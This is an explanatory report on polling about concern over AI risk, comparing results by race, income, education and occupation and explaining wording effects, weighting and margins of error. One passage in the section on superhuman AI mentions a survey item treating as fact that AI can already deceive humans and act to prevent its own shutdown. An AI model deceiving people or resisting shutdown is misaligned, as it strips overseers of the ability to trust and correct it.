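# Demographic differences in concern about AI risk, and what explains them

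## What surveys ask about AI risk, and how to read a gap between groups

Concern about AI, as surveys measure it, ranges from unease about present-day tools, such as chatbots and facial recognition, to fear of advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled humans across most tasks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent national surveys in the United States and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The level of concern varies by race, income, education and occupation, and researchers disagree about why.

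The apparent size of those differences depends a good deal on the survey question. Journalists and campaigners use the word "concern" for at least five kinds of answer, and the same person can easily sound worried in one and relaxed in another.

### Five things that polls call concern

The question with the longest recent record comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Since 2021 it has asked Americans how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life, with three main answers to choose from: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in a June survey, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In 2021 the figures were 37%, 18% and 45%. The question doesn't specify a danger, so someone who is tired of automated customer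 service and someone who expects a catastrophe can give the same answer.

Other pollsters ask whether people expect AI to do harm or good. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, 53% of adults expected more harm than good from AI in their own daily lives, while 34% expected the reverse. Gallup (2026) found only 39% for "more harm than good", but it asked about society and offered a middle answer, equal amounts of each, which 52% chose. That middle answer probably explains much of the gap between 53% and 39%. Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally.

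Wording affects survey results most when the subject is human survival. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Three weeks later the ABC poll asked people to rate the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 33% rated it high. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks. The first question measured concern and the second perceived risk, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Estimates of likelihood are closer to the ABC figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The result differs again when the question doesn't mention AI. In YouGov's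 *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

A fourth group of questions is about pace and restrictions. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) had asked nearly the same question in February, with "not sure" as an option, and found that 63% said too quickly. People who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily support a particular restriction, but Quinnipiac also asked about specific measures. In its poll, where most respondents distrusted the leaders of AI companies, 86% supported independent safety standards for those companies even if the standards slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies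 to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred that they slow down.

Finally, pollsters ask how much AI matters compared with other issues. Only 6% of the voters in *The Argument*'s poll put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off that list. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance over the past year than any other. People who rank AI low may still fear it, because a top-two question makes them weigh it against concerns like rent and medical bills, and most things people worry about would not make the list.

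The choice of question affects the gaps between groups as well as the overall results. Democrats are 7 points above Republicans on Pew's mood question (56% to 49%), 16 points above them on a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll (40% to 24%), and 22 points above them on whether AI is developing too quickly in the AP-NORC poll (76% to 54%). Sampling noise is too small to explain that much variation in the gap. A claim that one group is "more concerned about AI" than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which question the pollster asked.

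### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

To get a probability sample, a pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how this works for the panel behind its June survey. Staff mail a letter and a small reward to households chosen at random from the Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, they invite the adult with the next birthday. Those who join answer surveys, mostly online, for as long as they stay on the panel.

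Pew samples people at random, but some kinds of people are more willing to take part than others. About 12% of people respond to the recruitment survey, 74% of those then invited join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active in June, and 86% of the panelists selected for the June survey completed it, for a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Even the better American polls therefore rely on the small minority of people who agree to take part at every stage.

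An opt-in panel is made up of people who volunteered to answer questions online. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults this way through a market research company, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Opt-in polls are cheap and can be very large, but they introduce errors of their own, so Roser left them out of the comparison.

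Both kinds of poll need weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample resembles the population. Quinnipiac University (2026) weights its adult samples by region, gender, age, education, race, party and 2024 vote. In a June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters over web panels. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 185 Black respondents (18% of the sample) and 55 Hispanic respondents (5.5%). Weighting brought each group to 11%, so Hispanic respondents' answers had an average weight of 2 and Black respondents' answers about 0.6.

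This repairs the mix between groups. It cannot show whether the 55 Hispanic voters who answered think like the millions who did not.

### How surveys record race and class

Pollsters usually let people describe their own race and then sort the answers, but their sorting rules differ. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pew's White, Black and Asian groups contain only people who report a single race and are not Hispanic, while its Hispanic group includes people of any race. A non-Hispanic person who reports being both Black and White belongs to none of the four groups. Pew interviews in English and Spanish, so its Asian figures describe only English speakers and leave out some immigrants.

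AIPI instead asked people to choose one race or ethnicity from a list, so a Black Dominican American, whom Pew would count as Hispanic, had to choose between Black and Hispanic. AIPI also merged Asian, Native American and "other" respondents into a single column of 65 people, so readers can learn little about any one of those groups.

Class, meaning social position, is harder to measure. Surveys use income, education or type of job, and the three do not always match. A master electrician, for example, may earn more than a librarian with two degrees. Pew defines its income tiers more carefully than most, adjusting family income for household size and local prices, so that $40,200 in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, counts the same as $59,100 in San Francisco. "Middle income" then runs from two-thirds of the panel's median to double it, or about $51,900 to $155,600 for a household of three. AIPI divides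 education into two groups, with and without a bachelor's degree, so someone with a two-year associate's degree falls under "no college". Job type is often missing. Pew's February question on work separated full-time workers from part-time workers and retirees but did not cover type of job.

### The margin of error for a subgroup

Polls usually advertise one margin of error, for the full sample. A subgroup has fewer people in it and so a wider margin. For a simple random sample the formula is

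margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of the group giving a certain answer, n is the number of people in the group, and 1.96 is the multiplier that makes the range wide enough to catch the true share in 95 samples out of 100. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, and pollsters normally quote that value.

For the 185 Black respondents in the AIPI poll, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/185) = 0.072, or about ±7 points. For the 55 Hispanic respondents, it gives 1.96 × √(0.25/55) = 0.132, or about ±13 points. If half of those 55 favor a rule, the share among Hispanic voters could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many respondents.

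Weighting widens the margin of error further, because a few heavily weighted people can swing the result, so the sample behaves like a smaller one. In Pew's February survey, 127 respondents had heard nothing at all about AI. After weighting, they provided only as much information as 97 would have, which raised the margin from 8.7 to 10 percentage points. The published margins for other groups show the same effect.

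| Group | Respondents | Margin by the formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| White adults, Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 3,117 | ±1.8 | ±1.9 |
| Hispanic adults, same survey | 683 | ±3.7 | ±4.4 |
| Asian adults, same survey | 554 | ±4.2 | ±5.6 |
| Black adults, same survey | 505 | ±4.4 | ±4.9 |
| All likely voters, AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |

If weighting increased AIPI's subgroup margins of error by the same proportion as its overall margin, the ±7 would become roughly ±10 and the ±13 roughly ±18. These figures are approximate, and even they may be too small, because the formula assumes a random sample and AIPI used an opt-in panel.

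The margin of error for a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than either group's own margin. For White and Black adults in Pew's February survey, it is √(1.9² + 4.9²), or about 5.3 points. A 3-point difference between them could easily be chance, but an 8-point difference probably is not. The common shortcut of checking whether the two groups' ranges overlap is too strict, because the ranges would overlap even with a 6-point gap, which is outside the margin. In AIPI's poll, a gap between White and Hispanic voters would have to exceed about 14 points to be outside the margin, before any allowance for weighting.

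When two groups don't really differ, a comparison between them will still pass this test about one time in 20. AIPI's tables run to 82 pages, so they probably contain some of these false alarms.

### Raw gaps, adjusted gaps and shared worry

The raw gap is the observed difference between two groups. The adjusted gap is what remains after the analyst accounts for other traits, such as age or education. Suppose that 60% of people under 50 and 40% of older people worry about AI, whichever group they belong to. If 70% of group A is under 50, then 54% of group A worries. If only 40% of group B is under 50, then 48% of group B worries. The raw gap is 6 points, but the adjusted gap is zero because age explains the whole difference. Analysts usually account for many traits at once with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each trait contributes while holding the others fixed.

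Sometimes a gap between groups remains after accounting for other demographic differences. In Pew's February survey, 24% of Asian adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 43% of White adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults were still more optimistic after they accounted for gender, age, income and education.

Whether to use the raw or the adjusted gap depends on the purpose. A legislator who wants to know how Black constituents feel about AI needs the raw figure, because it reflects those constituents' actual ages and incomes. A researcher looking for causes needs the adjusted gap and has to choose carefully which traits to adjust for. If discrimination lowers a group's income and low income makes people worry about AI, then adjusting for income removes part of the gap the researcher set out to explain.

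Worry can be widespread even when groups differ in how common it is. Majorities of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, with about six in ten or more in the first three groups and somewhat over half among Black adults. Two groups can both be above 50% and still differ by 20 points, as Democrats and Republicans do on the AP-NORC question. A small group's difference also has little effect on the national total. If a group makes up 12% of adults and is 20 points below everyone else, it lowers the national figure by only 2.4 points, less than the 2.9-point margin of error that Labow reports for the AP-NORC poll.

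## Concern about AI by race and ethnicity

White Americans are more likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans to expect AI to harm society. Many people would guess the reverse, because some of the best-documented failures of AI harm minorities. Facial recognition, for example, works less well on darker-skinned women than on White men. In surveys, minorities express more concern than White Americans mainly when asked about a particular use of AI, such as police surveillance.

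### Expectations of AI in general

In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried and colleagues compared what four groups expected from AI over the next 20 years, for society and themselves. The figures are percentages of each group.

| Expected effect of AI | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society: negative | 43 | 36 | 35 | 24 |
| On society: equally positive and negative | 30 | 29 | 32 | 38 |
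| On society: positive | 15 | 18 | 15 | 30 |
| On society: not sure | 12 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| On them personally: negative | 33 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| On them personally: equally positive and negative | 27 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| On them personally: positive | 21 | 23 | 20 | 41 |
| On them personally: not sure | 18 | 24 | 27 | 10 |

The 8-point gap between White and Black adults on the question about society exceeds its margin of error of about 5 points, and the 7-point gap between White and Hispanic adults also exceeds its margin. Black and Hispanic adults barely differ. Asian adults are far below the other groups, 11 points below Black adults and 19 below White adults. They are also the only group in which more people expect AI to help them personally than to hurt them.

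Black adults were exactly as likely as White adults to expect AI to have a positive effect on society, so the table does not show that they are optimistic about it. The groups differed more in how many were unsure, especially about AI's effect on their own lives, where 27% of Black adults and 18% of White adults couldn't say. Among people who gave an opinion, 49% of White adults and 43% of Black adults expected a negative effect on society, which narrows the gap to about 6 points, barely more than its margin of error. Leaving out the unsure also cuts the gap on personal impact from 7 points to about 5, which could be chance. These calculations assume that the unsure would split like everyone else if they had to choose, and they might not.

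Black adults' uncertainty doesn't seem to come from having heard less about AI. According to Pew Research Center, 48% of them had heard or read a lot about it, about the same as White adults (46%) and Hispanic adults (47%).

Age and party don't seem to explain White adults' pessimism either. White Americans are older on average than the other groups, but in this survey 35% of people 65 and over expected AI to have a bad effect on society, compared with 48% of those under 30. Democrats were more negative than Republicans (43% to 37%), and Black Americans are heavily Democratic. Adjusting for age or party should therefore widen the gap between White and Black adults or leave it unchanged. This is an inference from separate tables, because Pew's statement about adjusted results covers only Asian adults.

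Asian adults were still more optimistic about AI, and still used chatbots more, after Pew adjusted for other demographic traits. Familiarity with AI can't explain much of the optimism. Sixty-eight percent of Asian adults had heard a lot about AI, but among all Americans who had heard a lot, 39% expected a negative effect on society, compared with 24% of Asian adults. Pew invited every Asian member of its panel, but it interviewed only in English and Spanish, and immigrants who speak neither language might answer differently.

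Seven in ten Asian adults use chatbots, and 47% use them daily. Overall use is lower among Black and Hispanic adults (49% each) and White adults (46%). These three groups differ more in what they use chatbots for. In each, 36% or 37% of employed adults use them at work, but 15% of Black adults and 13% of Hispanic adults have used one for emotional support or advice, compared with 7% of White adults. The figures for getting news are 18%, 17% and 10%, respectively. White adults' lower personal use might contribute to their pessimism or result from it, and a single survey can't show which.

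The groups disagree more about where AI will lead than about its speed, which majorities of all four consider too fast.

White adults also stand out on a question about using AI too little. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults how concerned they were that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI. Forty-seven percent of White adults had little or no concern about this, compared with 30% of Asian, 27% of Hispanic and 26% of Black adults. Part of the difference may again come from people who weren't sure. Even so, the gap of about 20 points is more than twice the gap between White and Black adults on AI's effect on society. If "concern about AI" included concern about missing its benefits, White adults would look like the least concerned group.

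### Opposition to superhuman AI

None of these questions distinguishes today's chatbots from the far more capable systems that companies are trying to build. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, makes this distinction. The firm ran the survey online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, reaching people by text message and through a panel. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned it.

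Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, meaning systems well beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task. They read that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take as little as a few weeks. This gave them more to react to, and perhaps more to fear, than Pew's one-line questions gave its respondents.

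Bryson Gillette then sorted people by how they thought developers should proceed. It counted 64% as opposed to building superhuman AI under current conditions, because they wanted it never built, or built only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Sixteen percent favored building it through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and another 16% were ambiguous.

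Compared with the sample as a whole, White adults were overrepresented among opponents (63%), Hispanic adults in the ambiguous group (27%), and Black adults among supporters (24%). The pattern was weaker for expert-level AI, meaning systems that perform as well as skilled human experts. Black adults made up 19% of supporters of building such systems, which Bryson Gillette describes as slightly above their overall share.

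These percentages are easy to misread. They give the share of supporters who are Black, and most readers want to know the share of Black adults who are supporters. Converting one into the other takes a short calculation:

share of Black adults in favor = (Black share of supporters × share of all adults in favor) / Black share of all adults

Black people are about 13% of American adults. If the sample matched that, about 30% of Black adults were in favor (0.24 × 0.16 / 0.13 = 0.30), compared with 14% of everyone else. The 24% is the Black share of roughly 320 supporters and has a margin of error of about 5 points. Even at the low end, 19%, the calculation gives 23% of Black adults in favor.

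The evidence for White adults is much weaker because it depends on what share of the sample was White. If the share was 60%, then 67% of White adults and 59% of other adults opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions. If it was 62%, the figures are 65% and 62%, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3. On either assumption, most adults in both groups were opposed.

Even the larger difference needs confirmation from a second survey. It is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that Black and White adults were equally likely to expect AI to benefit society. Supporters were also younger, more urban, much more likely to be male (66%) and more likely to work in tech than the public, so some of those traits may explain the apparent racial difference.

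Another possible explanation is that Black adults are more favorable toward AI because they know less about it. Bryson Gillette scored people on whether they knew what AI can already do. Seventy-two percent of high scorers opposed superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. High scorers were 72% White, while Black and Hispanic adults together made up 42% of low scorers. But the score may partly measure alarm, because people earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes either has a reason to oppose building something stronger. Pew's data also do not support the idea that Black adults have heard less about AI.

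### Day-to-day worry

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that tracks public attitudes to charitable causes, ran the second wave of its Pulse survey between February and April 2025. It asked about 5,600 adults how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Most worried little, with 37% answering "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all".

The write-up contradicts itself on race. The summary lists White adults among the groups that worried more, but the main text says that non-white respondents worried more and that Asian Americans worried more than White Americans. The text gives no percentages by race that would show which statement is correct.

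The main text is probably the better guide to Asian respondents. It describes their higher worry as somewhat surprising, because Asian Americans were also one of only two groups that leaned, on average, toward speeding up AI development. An analyst who remarks on an odd result has presumably looked at it closely, whereas the summary only names White adults in a list. But this is a guess about how the error arose, and it offers little information about Black or Hispanic respondents. Pulse shouldn't count as evidence that White Americans worry more or less than others.

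If Asian Americans do worry more about AI from day to day, that need not conflict with Pew's results, because a person can think often about the dangers of AI and still expect it to do more good than harm over 20 years. Asian adults use chatbots the most, so they may have more occasion to think about AI.

Rethink Priorities' method may also affect the size of the racial gaps it reports. According to *Pulse*, its report on the 2024 wave, the organization fills quotas of respondents and then applies a statistical model. The model predicts the answer of each kind of person, defined by traits such as age, sex, income, education, race, party and state, and weights each prediction by how many such people live in the country. When a group has few respondents, an estimate from this kind of model relies partly on everyone else's answers. This makes the estimate steadier but pulls it toward the national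 average, so a modest racial gap can look smaller than it would in a simple tally.

"Non-white" is also a poor category for this subject because it combines Asian adults, the most optimistic group in Pew's data, with Black and Hispanic adults, who lean negative. The average depends on how many of each a survey includes. In an American survey published in January 2019 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, being non-white had almost no link to support for developing AI (a coefficient of -0.02 in *Appendix C*). However, differences between the groups could have cancelled out.

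### Policing, welfare and health care

The clearest evidence that the order can reverse comes from the United Kingdom. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 adults in October and November 2024. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning each of eight uses of AI seemed.

The researchers drew on a randomly recruited panel and included extra Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills. The panel had only 353 Black members, so the researchers invited all of them, and 198 took part, about half the number they had aimed for. There were 433 Asian respondents. The margins of error are about 7 points for Black respondents and 5 for Asian respondents, before any allowance for weighting.

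Police use of facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. The public figure includes both groups, so the gaps with White respondents alone would be slightly larger. More than six in ten Black and Asian respondents chose false accusations as a worry, compared with 54% of the public. Software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits concerned 71% of Black respondents, compared with 59% of the public.

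By contrast, 80% of Black respondents and 80% of Asian respondents thought general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. Both groups were also more likely than average to see benefits in driverless cars, robotic care assistants and mental health chatbots. Fewer Asian respondents were concerned about robotic care assistants (49%, compared with 58% of the public).

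The Ada Lovelace Institute's press statement, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, describes underrepresented groups as more concerned about AI and less likely to see it as beneficial. This fairly describes Black respondents' views on AI in policing and welfare, but it is wrong about Black and Asian respondents' views on chatbots.

One plausible explanation is that attitudes depend on control. People can choose whether to use a chatbot and can close it if the answers are bad. They can't opt out of a police camera, and if the software makes a mistake, the person it misidentifies suffers the consequences. Similarly, welfare claimants can't choose another welfare office. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that minorities are simply warier of AI or keener on it.

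The researchers also calculated a net benefit score for each use by subtracting a person's level of concern from the level of benefit they saw. Black respondents tended to have lower scores than others on most uses, again except chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for other traits. With 198 people, the analysis could easily have missed a real gap of moderate size. It also adjusted for whether people thought technology was making society better, which may have hidden part of the gap if bad experiences have made some Black respondents doubt technology in general.

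Asian respondents had higher net benefit scores for most uses even after adjustment. The exceptions were facial recognition and software that predicts cancer risk from a scan. This resembles the optimism of Asian adults in Pew's data, but "Asian" in Britain refers mainly to people with roots in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, while the American category includes many more people of Chinese, Filipino, Vietnamese and Korean descent.

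There is less recent American evidence on specific uses of AI. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of adults would give AI at least a small role in identifying crime suspects, and 66% in developing new medicines. They compared the answers by education rather than by race, so their report doesn't show whether Black Americans share the worries about AI in policing found among Black people in Britain.

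For health care, the closest American figures by race measure use of AI rather than concern about it. In Pew's February survey, 39% of Asian adults had used a chatbot for medical advice, compared with 23% of Hispanic, 21% of Black and 18% of White adults. The difference between Black and White adults is small enough to be due to chance, but the survey shows no sign that Black Americans avoid AI for health questions. However, people choose to ask a chatbot for advice, while patients have no say when a hospital uses software to decide who gets treated first. The British results on policing and welfare suggest that people may feel differently about these two uses.

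The eight AI uses in the British survey and the ten in Pew's 2025 survey did not include hiring, so neither survey can show whether the order also reverses for hiring.

### The direction of the gap by question

| Type of question | Source | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on society | Gottfried and colleagues, US, 2026 | White adults most negative (43%), then Hispanic (36%), Black (35%) and Asian adults (24%) |
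| Effect of AI on oneself | Gottfried and colleagues, US, 2026 | White adults most negative (33%), but their gap with Black adults could be chance once the unsure are left out |
| Speed of AI's advance | Gottfried and colleagues, US, 2026 | Majorities of every group say too quickly; Black adults are the least likely to |
| Missing out by avoiding AI | Kennedy and colleagues, US, 2025 | White adults least concerned |
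| Building superhuman AI under current conditions | Bryson Gillette, US, 2025 | Supporters disproportionately Black; opponents perhaps slightly more White than the public |
| Day-to-day worry about AI | Rethink Priorities, US, 2025 | Unclear, because the write-up contradicts itself |
| Police facial recognition | Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, 2024 | Black (57%) and Asian respondents (52%) more concerned than the public (39%) |
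| Software assessing welfare claims | Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, 2024 | Black respondents more concerned than the public (71% to 59%) |
| Benefit of general-purpose chatbots | Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, 2024 | Black and Asian respondents more positive than the public (80% each, to 63%) |

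## Concern about AI by income, education and occupation

Rich and poor Americans are about equally concerned about AI, but the rich are much more likely to expect something good from it. College graduates are both more hopeful and more concerned than people without a college degree. Office workers worry more than manual workers about losing their own jobs to AI, while manual workers are more likely to think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives.

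The most detailed figures come from Quinnipiac University's March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults. Its tables divide people by household income, whether they have a four-year degree and, for those with jobs, type of work.

### Worry and hope by income

The figures below are percentages of each income band.

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $100,000–$200,000 | Over $200,000 |
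|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 40 | 39 | 39 | 31 |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 79 | 84 | 83 | 76 |
| Very or somewhat excited | 29 | 35 | 36 | 52 |
| More harm than good in daily life | 60 | 55 | 55 | 41 |
| More harm than good in health care | 54 | 45 | 45 | 29 |
| More harm than good in education | 62 | 63 | 71 | 62 |
| Had never used AI tools | 38 | 24 | 21 | 7 |

The share who were at least somewhat concerned differs by only 3 points between the bottom and top income bands, while the share who were excited differs by 23. The share who were "very concerned" drops in the top band, but that may be chance. The tables don't give the number of people in each band, and few households earn over $200,000. If the top band had about 150 respondents, its margin of error would be roughly 10 points after weighting. The differences on daily life and health care are too large to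 attribute to chance.

Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, so people could report both. In the top band, 52% were excited and 76% were concerned, so at least 28% must have been both (52 + 76 − 100). In the bottom band, at least 8% were both.

This helps explain why income matters so much more for the "harm or good" questions, which ask people to weigh AI's harms against its benefits. Two people with the same fears will answer differently if only one of them expects better medical care or an easier working day. Poorer people expect less benefit from AI, so the 60% and 41% on daily life don't prove that they fear it more.

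Answers to other questions about AI's benefits differ by income. Fox News (2026) found in April that 54% of voters with household incomes of at least $100,000 had a favorable view of AI. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* describes a poll of workers by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group. About 40% of workers with incomes of at least $100,000 thought AI would improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those with incomes below $50,000.

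Despite their optimism about AI, people in the highest income band were as likely as those in the lowest to think it would do more harm than good in education. People making between $100,000 and $200,000 were the most pessimistic about this. Most people in the highest band also opposed an AI data center in their community, although 41% supported one, compared with 21% to 26% in the other bands.

Responses differed most by income on health care. Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Large majorities in every income band wanted both the tool and a human, but 20% of people with incomes under $50,000 wanted to rely on a human alone, twice the share in any other band.

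### How the income gap has changed

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University asked 1,562 adults the same question about daily life. The table shows the percentage who thought AI would do more harm than good.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 46 | 55 | +9 |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 37 | 55 | +18 |
| Over $200,000 | 30 | 41 | +11 |
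| Four-year degree | 36 | 51 | +15 |
| No four-year degree | 48 | 58 | +10 |
| White-collar workers | 36 | 50 | +14 |
| Blue-collar workers | 54 | 59 | +5 |

In 2025 pessimism fell steadily as income rose. A year later the three lower income bands were within 5 points of each other, and only the richest households differed much from the rest. The gap between the top and bottom bands fell from 29 points to 19. This narrowing could be sampling error because the top band had so few people, but there is no sign that the gap widened. The 18-point rise in pessimism among people making $100,000 to $200,000 is well outside the margin of error.

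Better-off people became more pessimistic about AI in different ways between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls. Among those making $100,000 to $200,000, the share expecting more good than harm fell from 49% to 37%, so some optimists in this group probably changed their minds. Among those making $50,000 to $100,000, that share barely moved (36% to 38%), while the share with no opinion fell from 19% to 7%. Many people in this group seem to have gone from undecided to pessimistic. These are inferences from totals, because Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time.

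Like Quinnipiac, Gallup found an overall shift. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over about the same period. Gallup breaks that change down only by age, so its results can't confirm that the rise was larger among people with more money or education.

The same comparison doesn't work for the health questions because Quinnipiac changed the wording. In 2025 it asked about "medical advances", and 24% of adults expected more harm than good. In 2026 it asked about "health care", and 45% did. People may well think of a new cancer drug when they hear the first phrase and an insurance company when they hear the second, so the increase is weak evidence that opinion changed. The income gap was already large in 2025, when 35% of the lowest income band and 13% of the highest expected more harm than good.

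### Jobs, loans and insurance claims

The 2025 Quinnipiac poll also covered decisions that institutions make about people, asking whether respondents would be comfortable with AI being used for four tasks. These are the percentages who said yes.

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $100,000–$200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applications | 24 | 32 | 33 | 44 |
| Screening loan applications | 21 | 28 | 31 | 43 |
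| Screening health insurance claims | 15 | 25 | 25 | 32 |
| Helping police identify suspects | 51 | 56 | 52 | 56 |

People with higher incomes were more comfortable with the three kinds of screening. Those in the top income band were about twice as likely as those in the bottom band to be comfortable with AI judging loans and insurance claims, but most people in every band were uncomfortable with all three.

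Policing is the exception, because income and having a degree made almost no difference to whether Americans accepted AI tools such as facial recognition for identifying suspects (51% of graduates and 54% of other people were comfortable). In the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, however, Black and Asian respondents were much more concerned about police facial recognition than the public was. The two surveys come from different countries and asked different questions, but they suggest that income alone does not explain the racial gap on policing. If it did, poorer Americans should have been noticeably less comfortable than richer ones.

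### Worry about one's own job

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 32% of workers who described their jobs as white-collar were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, compared with 22% of those who described their jobs as blue-collar. Yet 59% of blue-collar workers thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 50% of white-collar workers.

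Blue-collar workers were about as likely as white-collar workers to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (73% to 71%), but 60% of blue-collar workers were not concerned at all about their own jobs. A plumber, for example, can reasonably believe that AI will eliminate many jobs but won't repair pipes. Similarly, union households in 2025 were more likely than non-union households to expect harm from AI in daily life (51% to 41%), but no more likely to worry about their own jobs.

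The 2026 gaps of 9 and 10 points between white-collar and blue-collar workers are close to what chance could produce. Quinnipiac interviewed 800 employed people, perhaps 310 of them white-collar and 270 blue-collar, so the margin of error for each gap is 9 or 10 points after weighting. Both gaps ran in the same direction in 2025, which is better evidence that they are real. That year, white-collar workers were slightly more worried about their own jobs (25% to 20%) and much less likely to expect harm (36% to 54%).

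Gender probably accounts for part of the gap in job worry between white-collar and blue-collar workers. Among employed people, 39% of women and 23% of men were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Judging from Quinnipiac's tables, men held about 73% of the blue-collar jobs and 43% of the white-collar ones. That difference alone would produce a gap of about 5 points, half of the one observed. Women also expect harm in daily life more often than men (61% to 49%), so gender alone would make the white-collar group more pessimistic about it. That group is instead 9 points less pessimistic, so the gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers of the same gender may be larger.

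There is also a group that the comparison leaves out. A quarter of employed people described their jobs as "something else", and they seem to have been the most worried. For the overall figure to come out at 30%, about 37% of the people who chose neither label must have been concerned about their own jobs:

(30 − 0.39 × 32 − 0.34 × 22) / 0.27 ≈ 37

Here 0.39 and 0.34 are the white-collar and blue-collar shares of employed people, and 0.27 is everyone else, including a few who didn't answer. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be a few points higher or lower. Women were much more likely than men to choose "something else" (32% to 18%), and people without degrees were more likely to choose it than graduates (28% to 18%). Care, retail and restaurant work would fit that category, although Quinnipiac does not list the jobs.

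Another pollster might have counted many of these workers as white-collar. NBC News (2026) asked employed voters what type of work they did and sorted the answers into professionals and managers, white-collar workers, and blue-collar workers. About 35% were blue-collar, nearly the same share as in Quinnipiac's poll, but all the rest fell into the other two groups. The comparison is rough because NBC surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, but it suggests that manual workers are easy to identify, while the label "white-collar" can cover jobs from lawyer to receptionist, depending on the pollster.

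Workers' concern about their own jobs was about the same in the three lower income bands (30% to 32%) and lower in the top band (21%), but strong concern fell steadily as income rose, from 14% in the bottom band to 6% in the top. Race may also matter, since Semafor reports that Black workers in the Ipsos poll were more likely than White workers to predict that AI would replace their jobs. Black adults can therefore be more pessimistic than White adults about their own work but less pessimistic about AI's effect on society, as in Pew's data.

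### Where education and income diverge

Graduates tend to earn more than other people, and like people with high incomes, they are more hopeful about AI. They are more excited about it, and fewer of them expect it to do more harm than good in health care (39%, compared with 47% of people without degrees). On several other questions in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, education and income are related to opinion in different ways.

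| | Degree | No degree | Under $50,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited | 43 | 31 | 29 | 52 |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 86 | 77 | 79 | 76 |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 73 | 68 | 72 | 63 |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI | 80 | 71 | 74 | 75 |
| Leaders of AI development do not represent their interests | 54 | 43 | 45 | 48 |
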